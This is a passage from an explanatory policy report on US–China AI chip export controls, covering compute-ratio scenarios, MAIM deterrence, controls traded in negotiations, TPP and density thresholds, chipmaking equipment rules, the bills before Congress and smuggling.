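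The effect of the sale also depends on what the rival uses the computing power for. If training a frontier model takes 15 units, the sale lets the rival train one when it could not before. If training takes 8 units or 30, the sale doesn't change whether the rival can train one, but it still lets the rival run more copies of the models it has.

Rhodium Group estimated how the real ratio of American to Chinese computing power would change under two policies. In the transactional scenario, Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. The ratio falls from a peak of 7 in 2027 to 5 by 2030, or to 3 if China succeeds in expanding its own chip production. In the strict scenario, Washington enforces its controls on smuggling and rental and withdraws the licences for Nvidia's H200 chips, which it began to allow in January 2026. The ratio is 12 instead of 6 in 2027,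 and by 2030 it is 17, or 5 if Chinese production does well.

On these figures, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead whether or not Chinese chipmaking succeeds, but it achieves much more if Chinese chipmaking fails. The dependence argument is strongest if restrictions cause Chinese chipmaking to succeed and access causes it to fail. Both policies then end at a ratio of about 5, and the transactional one also brings in revenue. The chip-design software episode is some evidence of such an effect, but it is far too small to establish one of this size.

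Rhodium Group thinks either policy would first require closing off smuggling and unregulated rental. Washington can hardly sell access on its own terms if Chinese companies can get it without its permission. Rhodium expects a muddled course between the two scenarios, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its most influential advisers keep changing.

### Speed, theft and third countries

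Fast development makes theft harder to prevent, because each new frontier model is another valuable file to protect, and a company that finishes one every few months has little time in between to vet staff and test its defences. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, list the balance between security and productivity among problems with no purely technical solution. They believe an intelligence service could spy on most AI companies with only a previously unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace chat program.

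Speed also makes stolen models obsolete sooner. Within months, for example, a thief who took GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 would have had a model much worse at hacking than OpenAI's newer ones. Slowing down, as Amodei proposes, would give defenders more time but also keep a stolen model useful for longer. Speed offers less protection if the thief can use the stolen model to improve its own models, as recursive self-improvement implies.

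Restrictions on third countries create a different conflict. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, citing a high risk of diversion to China, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The rule makes diversion harder, but it also makes honest buyers in those countries wait for permission. In a CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies in March 2026, 56 per cent said that licence reviews took more than 180 days on average, and 54 per cent said that they had lost business because of delays. Those companies have an interest in quicker licensing, but their answers fit Jamison's warning that restrictions send customers elsewhere.

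How quickly customers can leave depends on the product. A Malaysian company that cannot get an American model can download a Chinese one the same day. If it cannot get American chips, it needs another maker with comparable chips to spare. Jamison's warning therefore applies more readily to models than to the hardware the November rule covers. Supporters of denial think Washington has been too lax. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) argues that Washington cannot claim to want to win the race while it protects loopholes for China to exploit.

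### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other's response leaves both worse off. General-purpose AI is prone to this because an outsider can hardly tell civilian from military progress.

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, describes how such a dilemma developed between the United States and China. Researchers first proposed limits on computing power to prevent anyone from misusing AI, but American officials then applied the idea mainly to China. Many in Washington also came to believe that the first country to build AI with general human-level ability would gain a decisive strategic advantage. A government that believes this, whether or not it is true, has reason to act before its rival gets there, for example by attacking data centres. If Beijing thought American companies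 were close, it might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips.

The essay objects that the Chinese companies building the most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. That may be true, but a military can use an open-weight model without any connection to its developer, and the Chinese military has issued tenders for DeepSeek. Chinese officials can reason the same way about American companies, because American intelligence agencies have used Claude. Both governments therefore have reason to be suspicious, and assurances from the companies are unlikely to change their minds.

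The essay also argues that the controls have blocked international work on AI safety, and that this work cannot succeed without China. It points out that Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create a "perfect storm" for safety catastrophes, and that he now firmly supports winning it. He now thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build the technology first. Later events weaken the claim that controls rule out cooperation. In September 2026, with most of the chip controls still in force, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is a modest measure, though, and requires neither side to give up any capability.

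### "Superintelligence Strategy"

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now the head of AI at Meta. They propose that states prevent one another from gaining a monopoly on superintelligence, AI that would be vastly better than people at nearly all mental work.

*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects three alternatives to its own proposal. It argues that lifting all restrictions would help terrorists as well as researchers. A voluntary moratorium would not hold, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify compliance. An American crash programme to build superintelligence first, like the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb, would be visible to satellites and would provoke China to stop it before it succeeded.

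The proposal instead combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence comes from what Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival's superintelligence would endanger a state whether the rival used it for domination or lost control of it. Any state that saw such a project nearing completion would therefore try to disable it. Since every state can foresee this, none can expect a bid for monopoly to succeed, and all have less reason to attempt one.

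A state would begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training or make its chips fail more often, then openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply. It would next use missiles or bombs, and finally turn to broader hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this kind of deterrence already exists, because sabotage is much easier than protection. Building a large data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

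In their plan, nonproliferation targets terrorists and small pariah states. The great powers would share an interest in keeping advanced chips and dangerous model weights from such groups, much as they do with enriched uranium. American export policy, by contrast, mainly targets China. But the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and one of their own examples of illegal diversion is a site in Singapore that sends its chips on to China. Competitiveness covers what a state does to strengthen itself, such as making advanced chips at home and adopting AI in its armed forces.

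The plan would ease the conflict between winning the race and preventing the spread of advanced AI. If no state can gain a monopoly, the leader can tolerate a rival with advanced models, and both can cooperate against terrorists. Whether the plan would work depends mostly on the deterrence.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence and cooperation to racing, but finds several weaknesses in deterrence. Sabotage would probably slow progress without stopping it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept this, since they describe the stalemate as temporary and hope that states will use it to agree on verification. The paper also warns that threats of sabotage could lead to war. To reduce that risk, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree in advance on what each step of the escalation ladder means, rely on cyberattacks, and build data centres far from cities. These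 measures would limit the damage from an attack, but a government might still mistake limited sabotage for the start of a larger attack.

The paper also objects that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that full protection is impractical, and they suggest that states formally agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

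That reply is hard to reconcile with the nonproliferation part of the plan. Companies must protect their weights from criminals and terrorists but remain open to sabotage by major states, and the ladder includes stealing weights. As AI reduces the skill needed for a break-in, it becomes harder to keep out criminals and terrorists without also keeping out intelligence services.

States would also have to know which projects to attack. A data centre that trains an ordinary commercial model looks much like one that trains a dangerous successor. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting thresholds among the problems with no tidy solution. They suggest that AI systems inspect a site and report only whether it has kept the rules, an idea they call speculative but increasingly plausible. Without such inspections, the plan depends on leaders judging secret projects correctly, and the Cairo Review essay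 describes such misjudgement as the main danger of the race.

### Controls as bargaining material

All three strategies assume that a government will apply its controls consistently. In 2025 the United States and China began to use theirs as concessions in negotiations. CSIS writes that American officials had previously changed controls only when a rival's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed, and never to gain leverage in negotiations.

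In April 2025, after President Trump imposed high tariffs, China began to require licences to export several rare earths, metals that the arms, car and chip industries need. In May, after the Commerce Department clarified its rules on a chip made by the Chinese company Huawei, China stopped exporting rare earths altogether. The United States then restricted exports of chip-design software and ethane, which is used to make plastics and has no clear military importance. In June both sides backed down, and the United States also allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip.

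The next round began in late September, when BIS issued its affiliates rule. The rule extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign business at least half owned by listed companies, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* explains. Without the rule, a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. On 9 October China announced much broader rare-earth controls, which would have covered goods that other countries make with Chinese rare earths. It based them on a method the United States uses to control foreign goods made with American technology.

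Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, and each government then suspended its new measures for a year. According to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), the suspension applies to the affiliates of every listed company, including those with no connection to China. To settle its dispute with China, Washington therefore loosened a control that also covered its other rivals.

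Neither side has made the truce permanent. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the American suspension until 10 January 2027. On the same day, China also extended its suspension of new rare-earth controls until January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

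CSIS argues that such trades damage the controls themselves. Allies who adopt restrictions at Washington's request may still bear the costs after Washington drops its own, and they have reason to doubt that security was ever the purpose. Foreign customers learn that supplies can stop without warning, so they redesign their systems to avoid American products. CSIS also found that the truce had in effect paused every new American export control that might affect China.

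Public defences of the bargaining have been brief. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the extension gave the two sides "more time to see what we can do" on economic matters (*Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington*, 2026). The Chinese trade researcher Zhou Mi called a similar suspension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" (*China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, Global Times, 2026).

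A stronger defence is that the United States had little choice. China imposed controls on Japan in January 2026, and public data suggest that its rare-earth shipments there fell by 78 per cent in the first two months. American manufacturers would have faced a similar loss, and suspending a weeks-old rule was a small concession by comparison. But American officials said in September that Chinese rare-earth deliveries were falling short of what the United States had bargained for.

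The truce has not prevented all new controls either. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued the rule on the five third countries, which also restricts Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said this departed from the consensus between the two leaders (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Eight days after the rule, China nevertheless extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, while keeping the ban on sales to the American military. The Shenzhen meeting left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

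## How do controls on chips and chipmaking machines work?

The disputes left unresolved at the Shenzhen meeting are mostly about hardware, which, unlike models and methods, has to pass through customs. Very few companies can make advanced chips. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the ones sold on the open market, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all of the fast memory that sits beside them.

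Frontier models also need so many chips that large purchases are hard to hide. One of Nvidia's eight-chip servers from the H100 generation weighs about 130 kilograms and draws about 10 kilowatts. A cluster of 10,000 chips needs 1,250 of these servers, which together weigh more than 160 tonnes and draw nearly 13 megawatts. Smugglers have still moved chips in large numbers, but they need front companies, freight and a data centre, any of which can expose them. Chips also age quickly, so a rival that bought many two years ago has to buy again.

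### How the rules measure a chip

BIS defines an advanced chip by two numbers. The main one is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and these steps make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula doubles MacTOPS because the industry counts each step as two operations. Chipmakers' published speeds usually include the doubling, so one can multiply the published speed by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles.

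Multiplying by bit length keeps a chipmaker from getting a more favorable score by choosing which number format to report. Nvidia's H20 can do 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 296 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and its TPP is 2,368 either way. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

The other number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. Without a limit on performance density, a company could split one powerful processor into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, and let the customer connect them.

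Under the list entry for these chips, 3A090, a data-centre chip is controlled if it falls in any row of this table.

| TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

BIS treats chips in the lower two rows as less advanced and lets companies export some of them after giving notice. Since January 2026 it has used two further limits to decide how to treat applications to sell chips to China: a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read data from its attached memory.

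These are the results for three Nvidia chips, calculated from the company's published specifications. The density of the B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, is approximate.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Treatment for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9 | 4,000 | Below every line in the list entry, but subject to a separate licence requirement since April 2025 |
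| H200 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review, if the seller meets the conditions |
| B200 | 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 | 36,000 ÷ 1,600 = about 22 | 8,000 | Presumed refusal |

### How companies design chips to stay under the limits

Nvidia designed the H20 with a TPP 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, having already done something similar with the first version of the rules.

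In October 2022 BIS restricted a chip only if it both reached a score of 4,800, calculated in much the same way as TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition reflected how developers train large models, by dividing the work among thousands of chips that must constantly share results. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had a 600-gigabyte link. Nvidia cut the link to 400 gigabytes per second, left the processor unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800. It then made the H800 from the newer H100 in the same way. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, so good engineers could evidently work around the slower link.

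BIS closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the link-speed test, added one for performance density, and extended the licence requirement to more than forty other countries and to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which uses the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100 but with most of the computing capacity disabled. Disabling parts of the chip lowers its density as well as its TPP, because the full area still counts. Neither number measures memory bandwidth, which was higher on the H20 than on the original H100, at 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350.

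Memory bandwidth affects how fast a language model produces text, because the model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's active weights from memory. If those weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times, so the H20 is faster for a single user, although its TPP is only 15 per cent of the H100's. The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because one reading of the weights serves all of them and arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Training on a fixed body of text also depends mainly on arithmetic. But by early 2025 the leading models were improving through long chains of written reasoning, which they have to generate token by token during both training and use. This made the H20 valuable, even though it was designed to be poor at training.

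In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to send China the H20 or any chip with similar memory bandwidth or link bandwidth. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, and the government began to grant licences that summer. Meanwhile the company prepared another chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, with a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, just below the new licensing threshold of 1,400.

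A published numerical limit gives exporters certainty, but it also lets designers make chips that fall just within it. BIS could set the limit well below the chips it worries about, which would also restrict many harmless ones, or keep revising its numbers, as it has done. Each revision took a year or more, and in the meantime Chinese companies could buy the chips designed around the old limits.

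### From country caps to case-by-case review

The 2022 and 2023 rules dealt mainly with what a chip could do and whether its buyer was Chinese. In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to control how many chips each country could have. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided the world into three tiers.

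The United States and eighteen allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips freely. Licence applications for exports to China, Russia and the other arms-embargoed countries were presumed to be refused. Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, was capped at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) until the end of 2027. An H100- or H200-class chip has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap allowed each country about 49,900 of them.

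Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, about 1,700 such chips, did not count towards the cap. Large cloud companies from the top tier could avoid the cap by obtaining a general authorisation to build abroad, if they kept at least 75 per cent of their computing power in top-tier countries and put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside them. The rule also introduced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

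One advantage of caps over judging each customer is that officials need not decide whether a data centre in a third country is a front, because the total number of chips the country can receive is limited. But the caps also treated honest buyers in friendly states as if they might pass chips on to rivals. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. The administration objected that the rule was too complex and was insulting to the dozens of countries in its second tier.

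The current approach is nearly the reverse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, moved sales to China of chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, with the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. AMD's published speed for the MI325X works out to a TPP of about 20,900, so the bureau seems to have set the limit to fit a chip that already existed.

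An applicant has to meet a long list of conditions. The chip must have been commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. Sales to China must not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for Americans. Total shipments of a model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received of it. If American customers have received 900,000 H200s, for example, 450,000 may go to China. Each model has its own allowance, so MI325X shipments would be counted separately.

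These conditions stop a seller from designing a special chip for China and selling it by this route, because sales to China are limited to half of a chip's American sales, and such a chip would have none. The supply conditions also protect American companies from losing chips to Chinese buyers, but they don't stop those buyers' own stocks from growing.

A laboratory headquartered in the United States with no financial interest in the deal must test each shipment on American soil, although it may test only a sample of each batch. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so they have to pass through America on their way to China. President Trump had said that the government would take 25 per cent of H200 sales to China. The constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the money as an import tariff when the chips arrive for testing.

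The review is weakest on the remaining conditions, which concern the customer. The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, describe the buyer's security and screening, and list users from China and seven other places who will use the chips remotely. A buyer that rents out computing power needs permission to give undisclosed users model weights trained on the chips. The laboratory can test whether a chip matches the seller's description, but the seller learns about the buyer's customers largely from the buyer. For this class of chip, the US government has gone back to judging whether a Chinese customer is civilian or military, which it had largely stopped doing in 2022.

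The relaxation covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, so a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces presumed refusal. The same company might get a licence if it installs them in Shanghai, even though American officials have far less chance of inspecting them there. In November 2026 the Commerce Department further tightened controls outside China with a rule on third-party data centres (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

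### How American law reaches goods made abroad

The H200 is an American design, but the United States also claims authority over chips that foreign companies design and make. American export rules apply to goods in the United States, to American goods anywhere, and to foreign goods that contain more than a minimum share of controlled American parts, generally 25 per cent by value. The foreign direct product rule can also cover foreign products that contain no American parts.

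The rule covers a foreign item only if it meets two conditions. The first is that a company made it directly from specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment is the product of such technology. The second concerns where the item is going or who will receive it.

Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI processor and orders it from TSMC, which would make it in Taiwan. TSMC's production lines include machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so the chip meets the first half of the rule. It meets the second half if it exceeds the limits in the list entry and is going to China. If it meets both, TSMC needs an American licence to deliver the chip, even though it never enters the United States.

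The United States first showed how strong the rule was in 2020, when it applied a version to the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. The October 2022 rules extended the method to advanced chips and supercomputers generally. In December 2024 BIS applied it to chipmaking equipment, but exempted the Netherlands, Japan and some other countries whose own controls it considered adequate.

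Foreign companies comply because they can't easily do without American machines, software and customers. But allied governments object in principle to another country regulating what their companies sell to third parties.

### Machines and memory

Denying China finished chips achieves less if China can make its own, so other controls cover chipmaking itself. In October 2022 BIS required licences for American equipment going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and barred Americans from helping those factories without permission. For processors, "advanced" meant the generation the industry calls 16 or 14 nanometres, or newer. The restriction on help from Americans had an immediate effect because American engineers worked on site at Chinese plants.

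Lithography, which uses light to print circuits on a silicon wafer, is the hardest step to replace. Light with a shorter wavelength prints finer patterns. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the Dutch government has never allowed one to be shipped to China. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nanometres. The best of them, called immersion machines, place a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Only ASML and Nikon of Japan sell immersion machines in quantity.

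A factory can still make fairly advanced chips with immersion machines by dividing a fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them in turn. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, produced a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone this way in 2023. But each additional exposure takes time and has to line up almost exactly with the last, so the factory gets fewer wafers from each machine and more defective chips from each wafer. Controls on lithography therefore raise the cost of each good chip and reduce how many a factory can produce, rather than setting a fixed limit on what China can make.

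American rules alone could not have done this, because the decisive machines are not American. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands began to require them for its newer immersion machines that September, and a year later took over the licensing of two older models that the United States had been restricting. Neither government went as far as the United States wanted. Chinese plants that did not make advanced chips could still buy many older tools. Chinese customers bought heavily before and after the rules took effect, and accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024.

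In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the control list. Makers of HBM stack several memory chips, connect them vertically and mount the stack next to the processor, which is how an H20 reaches 4,000 gigabytes per second. The control covered any such memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre, a threshold low enough to include all HBM then in production. The foreign direct product rule extended the control to the two South Korean makers, SK Hynix and Samsung.

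South Korea's position is also awkward because both companies own large memory factories in China that need a steady supply of restricted equipment. Washington used to let them import it under standing permissions, but replaced these with yearly approvals at the end of 2025.

Taiwan matters mostly because of TSMC, and a failure at the company shows how hard it can be to identify the real customer. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company. CSIS later reported that TSMC had made more than two million of these pieces before it noticed. In January 2025 BIS told chip factories everywhere to presume that any advanced processor they make for an unvetted designer is restricted, unless a trusted company confirms that it has too few transistors to qualify.

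### What China makes, and what it declines to buy

Public figures for Chinese output vary widely, partly because of that hidden supply. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C, then its best AI chip, in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Counts that include chips assembled from stockpiled TSMC silicon overstate what Chinese factories can make themselves.

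Converting to TPP helps to weigh the quality of chips against their quantity. A 910C performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 12,800, about four-fifths of an H200's. If Huawei met its plan for 2026, its 600,000 chips would have the same total TPP as about 485,000 H200s. The plans Huawei announced in September 2025 suggest slow progress from there.

| Huawei chip | Planned release | TPP, from Huawei's stated speed | Nearest Nvidia chip |
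|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | During 2026 | 8,000 | About half an H200 |
| Ascend 960 | Late 2027 | 16,000 | H200 (2024) |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 32,000 | Slightly below the B200 (2024–25) |

By Huawei's own schedule, its chips would match the H200 more than three years after Nvidia first sold it. The 950 even scores lower than the 910C, perhaps because the 910C joins two pieces of silicon in one package, while the 950 is a smaller design that is easier to make in volume with the machines China has. Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 910Cs and exceeds the total computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system of early 2025, though it uses about four times the electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so this is a reasonable trade as long as Huawei can get enough chips.

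Memory may limit China's output of AI chips more than processors do. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, could produce about two million stacks of HBM in 2026. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 250,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. Huawei stockpiled foreign stacks before the December 2024 rule and has announced memory of its own design. On these estimates, once the stockpile runs out, the control on memory could prove more effective than the limits on Nvidia, which attracted much more attention.

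Beijing has meanwhile limited purchases of the chips that Washington allows to be sold to China. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. In September they told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. When the United States opened the way for H200 exports in January 2026, Chinese customs officers at first blocked the chips. Later that month, according to Reuters, Beijing let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy more than 400,000 H200s, but at the end of February Nvidia still had no revenue from these sales.

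This record is evidence against the argument that American sales would keep China dependent. The Chinese government treated foreign chips as a supplement that it could ration to protect demand for Huawei's. But it did not refuse them altogether, because the supply was too large to ignore. 400,000 H200s would have equaled about four-fifths of the 910Cs Huawei planned to make that whole year. An approval of that size does much to relieve the shortage that the equipment and memory controls are meant to create.

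### The bills before Congress

The January rule is an executive decision, so a president can change it again at any time, including in exchange for rare earths. Many members of Congress want to limit that power. Their earlier attempt, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. The Senate passed it, but lawmakers dropped it from the annual defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

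Its successor is the AI Overwatch Act, which borrows from how Congress oversees arms sales. Representative Brian Mast introduced it in December 2025, and his draft applied to any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* summarises a version under which the administration would have to notify Congress before approving an export to China or another listed rival. Congress would then have 30 days to block the export by joint resolution. The president could veto that resolution, so opponents of a sale would usually need two-thirds of both chambers. Having to publish its reasons to a hostile committee may restrain an administration more than the threat of a block.

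The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, reflects lessons from the H20. It counts a data-centre chip as "covered" if it reaches the familiar thresholds for TPP and density, or if its memory bandwidth reaches 1,400 gigabytes per second. The H20 is below the TPP and density thresholds but is covered because of its memory bandwidth. A stricter class includes chips with a TPP of at least 21,000, chips above 1,600 TPP with a density of at least 21, and any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reaches 4,800 TPP.

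Half of a B200, sold as a separate chip, would have a TPP of 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000. It would pass both numerical limits in the January rule and would then have to meet only the conditions about American sales. Under the April bill, its density of about 22 and its launch date would each put it in the stricter class. An H200, with a density of 19.4 and a launch in 2024, would stay in the less strict one. The bill would also have ended existing licences and blocked new ones until the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

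The version now in the defence bill would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). BIS already refuses licences for those chips by default, so at first little would change in what Chinese companies can buy from America. But the bill would stop a president from offering Blackwell chips in a trade negotiation during that time. The text would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under President Biden, quoted in Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026).

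The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, would change more. It is meant to bring allied controls up to the American level, by diplomacy if possible and otherwise by extending American jurisdiction. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, the original bill would have banned sales of immersion DUV machines and cryogenic etching tools to anyone in China. An amendment removed the etching tools. The Office of Senator Kim also lists five Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC, CXMT and Huawei, whose plants would lose access to all foreign equipment, servicing and technical support. Lithography machines need constant adjustment and spare parts, so a ban on servicing would gradually reduce the output of machines China already owns.

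Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which went before a House committee in April, agencies would first identify "chokepoint" equipment by checking whether any rival country makes a comparable product in high volume. A tool could therefore come off the list once a Chinese company produced a comparable one in high volume. Allied governments would have 240 days to adopt equivalent controls, with one possible extension of 60 days. If they did not, the Commerce Department would regulate their companies' exports itself. Its authority could cover any foreign machine that contained even a small amount of controlled American content, or a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip, so almost all of them would be covered. If an ally later adopted matching controls, the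 American ones could lapse, and they would return if the ally weakened its own.

The defence bill sets a deadline of 150 days. Stan (2026) reports in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* that servicing at Chinese chip factories would need a licence, factories in China with non-Chinese owners would be exempt, and the provisions would expire after five years. The exemption would cover Samsung and SK Hynix. McGuire considers the text softer than the original, but says it would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that China can buy today.

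ASML has the most to lose. In October IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the company's at-risk sales at up to $9 billion. ASML told Dutch members of parliament that the restrictions could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said the MATCH Act goes "way too far" and travelled to Washington on 9 December to lobby against it. Supporters answer that partial controls are worst for everyone, since American toolmakers lose Chinese customers to allied competitors while Chinese factories lose little. Controlling a machine that China can't replace is effective leverage, but if Washington uses American law to compel the Dutch, it may lose the cooperation on which the extreme ultraviolet ban depends.

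The third chip measure in the package, the Chip Security Act, would give the Commerce Department a year to require proof that exported chips have not been smuggled. When lawmakers moved in July to add all three measures to the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its own version of the bill that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

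Support for the chip measures grew in early December, when senators questioned Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia's board has rehired as chief executive. They asked whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China through Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. Huang denied sharing sensitive information, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Shortly before the hearing, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott approved the three bills, which allowed negotiators to include them.

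On 8 December 2026 the House and the Senate released separate drafts with identical language on export controls. The House draft is titled the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). As of 9 December the controls were not yet law. A vote was possible that week, and both chambers still had to pass the same text and send it to the president.

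## How do rivals obtain computing power despite the controls, and how are the gaps closed?

Few of the H200s that Washington now lets China buy have arrived. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, put the number at about 40,000 by November 2026. Smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely matter much more, and Grunewald estimates that they probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

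Chinese companies can get around the chip controls in three main ways: buying smuggled chips, buying chips through subsidiaries in other countries, or renting chips in foreign data centres. Smuggling has been illegal under American law from the start. Subsidiaries have needed a licence since 2023, although for about a year exporters had some reason to doubt that they did. Renting was generally legal until 19 November 2026, when a new rule began to require licences for renting large amounts.

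### Smuggling

In a typical case, a little-known company outside China orders far more chips than its business seems to need, and brokers ship the servers to China. Chinese law does not forbid selling them, so resellers there can advertise.

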